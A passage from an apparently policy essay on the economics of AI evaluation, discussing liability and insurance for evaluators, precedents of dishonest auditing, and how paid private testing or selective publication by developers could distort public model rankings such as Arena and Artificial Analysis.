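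Liability could make up the difference only if the penalty were very large. With a 1% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed 300 times the evaluation fee. At an invented price of $200,000 per evaluation, that is $60 million, about three and a half times what METR received through the Audacious Project. A court can't collect more than an evaluator and its insurer can pay, so beyond some point the prospect of a worse disaster would not add to the deterrent.

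The threat of lawsuits could also drive away careful evaluators or encourage them to attach disclaimers to every finding. Brundage and colleagues want governments to protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, without leaving a gap in which nobody is liable. They also want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to insist on explicit cover when buying AI systems from leading developers. These insurance measures would give insurers more reason to care about the quality of evaluations.

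Experience in other fields offers little evidence that danger alone keeps reviewers honest. The factories in Gujarat polluted air and water that other people used, yet their auditors routinely reported false readings until someone began to check them. The FDA cares strongly about its reputation for safety, but it also wants to be known for prompt decisions, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that deadlines bring these goals into conflict. High stakes justify paying for repeat checks but don't ensure that anyone carries them out.

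### Public rankings of AI models

Yahoo's directory is a much closer precedent for public rankings of AI models than for safety tests. Artificial Analysis runs models through a range of tests and combines the scores. Arena shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better and ranks the models by the votes. Both help people choose among products, as Yahoo did, and a customer who picks a disappointing model can usually try another the same day.

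The distinction between a review fee and paid placement applies well to these rankings. A developer who buys a private test from a ranking company is paying for a review, much as a site owner paid Yahoo for one, but if the sale improves the model's published position, it has become paid placement. The FTC staff's 2002 advice on disclosure would apply with little change.

Private tests could distort a ranking even if nobody changed a score. A developer might test ten equally good versions of a model and publish only the best result. If luck varied each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the published score would be about 15 points too high on average. Yahoo's customers had no similar advantage, because most sites appeared in alphabetical order however many times their owners had applied. A ranking company could prevent this distortion by publishing every result or by retesting the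 chosen version from scratch. For safety evaluations, Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the same version of a model available so that outsiders can repeat the tests and developers can't select their best runs.

If a company bought its position in a ranking, customers would mostly lose money and time, so ordinary disclosure may be an adequate remedy. Disclosure would not be adequate if buyers or officials took a high rank as evidence of safety. Models rank high mainly for being capable and pleasant to use, and a model that is better at finding flaws in software may rank higher because of the same ability that makes it more useful to an attacker.
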